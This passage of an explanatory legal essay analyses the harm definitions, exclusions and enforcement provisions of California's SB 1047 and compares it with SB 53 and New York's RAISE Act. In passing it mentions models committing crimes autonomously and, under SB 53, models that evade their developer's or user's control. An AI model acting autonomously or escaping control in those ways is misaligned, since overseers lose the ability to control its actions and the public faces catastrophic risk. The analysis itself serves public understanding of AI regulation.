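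Under the combined-software exclusion, harm from a covered model combined with other software did not count if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause it. For example, a criminal might connect a covered model to an existing hacking tool just to translate the tool's menus. The exclusion would apply because the tool would do the same damage without the model.

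This wording works less well when the danger comes from the model itself. If a model planned an attack and carried it out through an ordinary web browser, its developer might have argued that the model did nothing to improve the browser. The state could have answered that the browser was harmless until the model directed it. A court would probably have accepted that answer, but clearer drafting would have avoided the dispute.

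The developer exclusion removed from the definition any harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. It matters mainly for derivatives, because the definition counted harm from a modified copy even when all of the danger came from the modification. In other cases it seems to add little, because if a model materially enabled a harm, creating the model usually did too.

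Calvin gave the example of a malicious actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily. The original developer would not be responsible, because its model made no difference. Few criminals could build a model comparable to one that cost over $100 million to train, so this case would be rare. In a more likely case, an attacker could have achieved the same result by modifying a smaller, freely available model.

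The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges applying this exclusion would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. Mowshowitz wrote that the harm also had to result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care, but the definition did not require that. The bill dealt with reasonable care separately, in the developer's duties.

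### A $600 million outage

Suppose an attacker wants to shut down a regional power grid. Without mentioning the grid, they ask a covered model how network connections work and why the program they are writing keeps crashing. The model never describes an attack. The finished program causes an outage that does $600 million of damage but kills nobody.

Under the June text, this was probably a critical harm. The damage exceeded $500 million, the grid was critical infrastructure, and the model had enabled the attack at least slightly. The developer's best defense would have been the public-information exclusion. It would cover the explanation of network connections, which many textbooks contain, but might not cover the repairs to the attacker's program, because the corrected code existed nowhere else.

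Under the final text, the state would first have had to show that the help was material. It probably was if the attacker had been stuck for months and was about to give up, but probably not if they were a good programmer who would have fixed the crashes in a day. Many cases would have fallen in between, and a court would have had no definition of "materially" to apply.

The state would also have to show that the model gave "precise instructions" for conducting a cyberattack. It could argue that exact, line-by-line corrections to the program that shut down the grid met this requirement, and that the model did not have to identify the program's purpose. The developer would reply that instructions for repairing a program are not instructions for conducting a cyberattack. The developer has the better argument, because the state's reading would cover almost any useful programming help that was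 later used in an attack. Still, the bill did not define "precise", and the state's case would be stronger if the model had rewritten the part of the program that disabled the grid.

The autonomous-conduct prong would be of little use to the state here, because the attacker directed the work and nothing available to the model indicated that it might be aiding a crime.

The state could still argue that the outage fell under the catch-all prong, which compared harms by severity and did not require the model's help to take any particular form. A $600 million outage is at least as severe as the $500 million attacks in the cyberattack prong. The state could also cite a clause near the end of the bill that required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer would answer that "other grave harms" meant harms that the specific prongs did not deal with. If the catch-all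 included every large cyberattack that lacked precise instructions, the requirement for precise instructions would have almost no effect. A court would probably have agreed with the developer, but the result was far from certain.

The catch-all would matter more if the model had found an unknown flaw in the grid's software and the attacker had worked out how to exploit it. The model's help would almost certainly be material, but it might not amount to precise instructions. The state would then have to rely on either a broad reading of "precise" or the catch-all.

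### Arguments over the final wording

Supporters presented the August changes largely as clarifications of ordinary law. Calvin wrote that the developer exclusion showed the bill was not meant to override the usual rules on causation, and Mowshowitz made a similar point about "materially". If they were right, the changes mainly benefited developers by giving them more certainty, though the undefined terms limited this.

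In the LessWrong comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader raised a different objection to the catch-all. The reader imagined a governor who sees an AI-generated political image, calls it a threat to democracy and asks the attorney general to shut down the model that made it. The reader feared that a sympathetic court could treat the image as one of the "other grave harms". Others replied that the bill was specific about catastrophic harm and that the courts would follow the text. The replies are convincing about the image, because its harm would have to be comparable in severity to mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

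The reader then predicted, more modestly, that the bill's Board of Frontier Models would issue guidance on misinformation and that developers would restrict their models in response. Someone answered that nonbinding guidance differs from a judge holding a company liable. That is true, but a cautious company might follow the guidance anyway, especially if it could not tell what the catch-all covered.

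Another reader thought the "ordinary person" standard was too strict for hacking. Most people cannot write a good computer virus, so a developer could not rely on the exclusion just because many experts can. The reader worried that the bill would effectively ban useful programming models whose safeguards users could bypass, and suggested excluding anything a human expert could provide, at least for cyberattacks. The reader also thought that companies with insecure software should fix it.

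The reader had a point about new code, which has no public source even when it uses familiar techniques. But the bill banned a model that could write a virus only if the virus created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparable, and the model's help was material. An expert standard would also have excluded most of the help that the cyberattack prong was meant to cover. Experts can already attack critical infrastructure, and a large part of the danger is that a model might let many other people do it too.

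Both houses accepted the definition as it stood on 22 August. According to FastDemocracy (2024), the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's amendments 30–9 the next day.

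## Enforcement language, the veto and the later laws

The definition of critical harm described what developers had to guard against, but the state could act before any critical harm occurred. In the enrolled text, the bill's enforcement section, 22606, allowed fines for a breach of duty that caused much smaller harm, such as one injury or a few damaged computers. A critical harm also did not by itself make a developer liable. A developer that had met all its duties would have owed no fine under the bill, even if someone had used its model to cause such harm.

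### How Section 22606 changed

The February version of SB 1047 required the Attorney General to sue ("shall commence a civil action") if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill. The court could then issue an injunction, including an order to delete the model, but only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Fines didn't require harm or such a risk, so a court could have fined a developer for failing to file its safety protocol even if nobody was ever in danger.

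The February text listed a full shutdown of the model in a separate paragraph, where the condition did not apply. That made little sense, since an order to shut down a model is a kind of injunction. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the condition also covered shutdowns and damages, but still not fines. The committee's staff also described the Attorney General as authorized, rather than required, to sue.

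Wiener had agreed with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure enforcement, and the version printed on 3 July contains the resulting changes. It kept the basic arrangement of conditional injunctions and unconditional fines, which the August amendments then reversed.

| Part of Section 22606 | February | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Must sue | May sue | May sue |
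| Condition for fining a developer over its safety duties | None | None | Death, bodily harm, harm to property, theft, or imminent risk to public safety |
| Basis of the maximum fine | Development cost, excluding labor | Probably the cost of computing power | Cost of computing power |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30% | 10%, then 30% | 10%, then 30% |
| Condition for an injunction | Harm or imminent risk | Harm or imminent risk | None stated |

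Basing the maximum fine on computing cost instead of development cost usually favored developers, because development also involves data, equipment and failed experiments. If a model cost $160 million to develop, excluding labor, and $100 million of that was for computing power for training, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $16 million to $10 million. The change probably dates from July, because Calvin does not list it among the August amendments.

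### Fines for smaller harms

Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to test whether users can remove the model's safeguards against hacking, but skips the test to meet a launch date. A user then removes the safeguards and, with the model's help, wipes a dental practice's computers, which costs the dentist $40,000.

This falls far short of a critical harm. But the enrolled text required a developer to implement its protocol "as written", so skipping the test was a violation, and the damaged computers were harm to property. If the model took $100 million of computing power to train, the state could ask for a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. A court would probably have set a much lower fine in a case like this.

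The state would still have to prove that the violation caused the harm. If the skipped test would have missed the weakness anyway, the developer could argue that skipping it made no difference. The developer could also argue that the hacker caused the damage and the developer at most enabled it, since the fine required a violation that "causes" harm, while the definition of critical harm also included harm that a model "materially enabled". That argument might well have failed, because courts often hold people responsible for harm that they negligently allow someone else to do, but the difference in wording gave it some support.

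The condition could also be easier to meet than it looks. Bodily harm had to be to "another human", but the condition did not specify that stolen property had to belong to someone else. If poor security allowed a thief to copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the state could argue that the violation had caused a theft from the developer. The state would probably also argue that the stolen model was an imminent risk to the public.

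The maximum fine depended on the cost of training, so it did not grow with the harm. If a violation led to a $600 million power outage, the maximum first fine for the same model would still be $10 million, less than 2% of the damage. The Attorney General could also seek monetary damages, which would matter far more in such a case, and punitive damages for especially bad conduct. The February text had reserved monetary damages for "persons aggrieved", but the enrolled text did not specify who would receive them, although it did direct the fines to a state law enforcement fund.

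It was also unclear when a violation counted as "subsequent". For a $100 million model, the maximum penalty for three harmful violations proved in one lawsuit would be $30 million if each counted as a first violation, and $70 million if the second and third counted as subsequent.

The harm condition did not apply to some of the bill's fines. The state could fine operators of large computing clusters for failing to check their customers, and auditors for certain kinds of misconduct, up to $50,000 for a first violation. Separate, smaller fines for retaliating against whistleblowers also required no proof of harm.

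### Injunctions before any harm

Under the August amendments, the Attorney General could still sue for an injunction, but some accounts made the state's remaining power sound smaller than it was. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported for TechCrunch that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but could still seek an injunction. Read literally, the first claim contradicts the second, because seeking an injunction means suing.

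The enrolled text of SB 1047 allowed the Attorney General to sue "for a violation of this chapter" and to seek an injunction without showing harm. If a developer refused to publish its safety protocol, the state could ask a court to order publication, but it could not fine the developer unless the refusal caused harm or an imminent risk. If a developer was about to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping terrorists make a pathogen, the state could ask a court to stop the release. It might also seek a fine, because the imminent-risk condition did not require anyone to have been hurt.

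The state lost the power to fine developers for harmless violations. Those fines could have been an important deterrent, because a company that expects only a court order to comply has less reason to comply early.

Calvin argued that removing the old condition on injunctions merely brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a plaintiff must show a threat of irreparable injury. That is the usual rule for private plaintiffs, but the state can often get an injunction more easily. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government body seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that expressly provides for one, and is likely to win the case, courts should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption. The Attorney General could have relied on it to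 enforce SB 1047.

Calvin also noted that the bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies. The change probably made such orders less likely but did not rule them out, because the enrolled text still allowed injunctions in general and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

### Anthropic's letters and the duty of care

Anthropic was the most influential company in the August negotiations. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It mainly proposed replacing most enforcement before any harm with liability after a catastrophe. Companies would write their own safety plans, and if a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. The threat of liability would give companies a reason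 to write good plans without the state judging the details in advance.

One argument for this approach is that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so detailed rules might have forced companies to spend money on the wrong ones. Critics could answer that a company may be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, that liability cannot help people who have died, and that a company might take a risk it would regret only if it led to harm.

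Anthropic asked to limit early enforcement to companies that failed to adopt, publish or follow a safety plan, false statements about the plan, and imminent catastrophic risks. The August amendments restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked, because a company that only failed to publish its plan would usually have faced no fine. They restricted injunctions less than it had asked, because the state could have sought one for any violation.

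The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and the requirement for uniform prices, both of which Anthropic had opposed. They kept the customer checks for computing clusters, which Anthropic had wanted removed. Anthropic had asked for one change to the definition itself, to clarify that critical harm did not include military or intelligence use, but the enrolled text contains no such exclusion. The text does exempt developers from duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract, which would have addressed part of Anthropic's concern.

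The most important change to developers' duties was from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The June text required a developer's safety protocol to provide reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enrolled text required the protocol to set out protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk. This shifted the standard from how confident a developer could be about the result to what the developer did.

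For example, a developer might run every good test available on a new kind of model and still be unable to tell whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The developer would have trouble giving reasonable assurance, but might well have taken reasonable care. Calvin defended the new wording by saying that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. The change made the duty more familiar to courts, but it also meant the bill added less to what developers might already owe under ordinary negligence law.

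The new standard did not apply to the bill's existing ban on releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. That ban did not mention care, so a developer that tested carefully but reached the wrong conclusion could still have broken it. A court might have been reluctant to punish such a developer, especially since its care would be good evidence that the risk had looked reasonable at the time.

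The enrolled text listed four factors for courts to consider when judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks of critical harm. The list gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for, but the February text already contained very similar factors, which the Frontier Model Division was to consider when drafting model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people.

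The comparison with other developers would have counted against a company with weaker safeguards than its rivals, but if the whole industry was careless, each company could have cited the others' practices in its defense. The bill limited this problem by making none of the considerations conclusive.

The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. The bill as it stood in June would have required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying, and to describe the critical harms that the company's models might cause or enable. Perjury generally requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest mistake would not normally have been a crime. However, if a person states something without qualification and does not know it to be true, California law treats the statement as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer therefore had some reason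 to worry about certifying predictions about an untested technology, particularly when the bill did not define "mass casualties".

The enrolled text replaced the certification with a signed "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General. Calvin wrote that the bill created no new criminal liability, though existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies still applied. An officer who lied could still have faced charges, so the change mostly helped honest officers who feared prosecution.

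On 21 August, after seeing the Appropriations amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. One of its remaining concerns was that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. This reading largely matches the wording of the final enforcement language.

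Other large developers remained more critical. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner noted that his concerns were about which models it covered. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

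Newsom did not criticize the list of harms, the $500 million threshold, the words "materially enabled" or the exclusions. His first objection did apply indirectly to the definition, because a harm counted as critical only if a covered model or its derivative had caused or materially enabled it. A pandemic started with the help of a cheap model trained only on biological data would not have been a critical harm under the bill, however many people died. To fix this, Wiener would have had to change which models the bill covered rather than the definition.

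The second objection is less convincing against this bill. Using models in hiring or lending may well need regulation, but the bill dealt with catastrophes. A general-purpose model might help with a weapon in a setting nobody had classified as high-risk. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The Legislature did not override the veto. An override would have required two-thirds of the members of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48.

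### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed its first Senate vote 37–0, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments brought it largely into line with SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

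SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm". The first version of the RAISE Act kept SB 1047's term and much of its wording.

| | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | As in SB 53 |
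| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | As in SB 53 |
| Causal wording | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled" | As in SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 specifies a number of casualties, which no version of SB 1047 did. It also doubles the damage threshold to $1 billion, although the Future of Life Institute had already objected to $500 million. The harm must come from a single incident, and only damage to property or loss of property counts toward the damage threshold, so a fall in a company's share price does not.

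SB 53 applies both thresholds to weapons. A radiological device that killed nobody but destroyed more than $1 billion of property could therefore qualify without a catch-all clause if a model had given "expert-level assistance" in making it.

SB 53 is much narrower on cyberattacks. It covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but not attacks that a person carries out using a model's instructions. Suppose a hacker follows a model's directions to shut down a power grid, and two hundred people die. The enrolled text of SB 1047 would have counted this as a critical harm if two hundred deaths were "mass casualties". SB 53 probably would not cover it because a person directed the attack, even though the law requires only 51 deaths or serious injuries.

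SB 53 also narrows the crimes that a model might commit by itself. SB 1047 would have covered any crime in the Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while SB 53 lists murder, assault, extortion and theft. SB 53 also replaces the catch-all with a clause covering models that evade the control of their developer or user and thereby create a risk of harm above one of the thresholds.

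SB 53 keeps two of SB 1047's exclusions in similar form. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. Information does not count if it is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. This wording deals better than SB 1047's with a model that gathers scattered facts into usable instructions, since the separate facts are not substantially similar to the instructions. It also does not depend on what an ordinary person could find or understand. SB 53 adds an exclusion for lawful activity by the federal government, which resembles the change Anthropic requested in 2024.

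The laws differ most in how they use their definitions. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, to follow that framework, and to report serious incidents. It does not set a general standard of care or ban the release of dangerous models.

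Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish its framework, breaking it, making certain false statements or failing to report an incident, without proving that anyone was harmed. SB 1047 would not have allowed a fine for failing to publish a protocol unless the failure caused harm or an imminent risk, but it would have allowed up to $10 million for a first harmful violation involving a $100 million model. SB 53 is therefore stricter about paperwork but much weaker when a developer's carelessness hurts someone, although injured people can still sue under other laws.

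In this respect SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal than SB 1047 ever was. It makes published safety plans enforceable before any harm occurs, as Anthropic had suggested, but leaves out the clause that would have made a plan's quality relevant to liability after a catastrophe.

The first version of the RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047. Its fines of $10 million and $30 million matched SB 1047's maximums for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, but did not rise with the cost of training. It had a stricter rule for harm inflicted by another person, holding a developer responsible only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's act was a reasonably foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. SB 1047 had left most of those questions to the courts.
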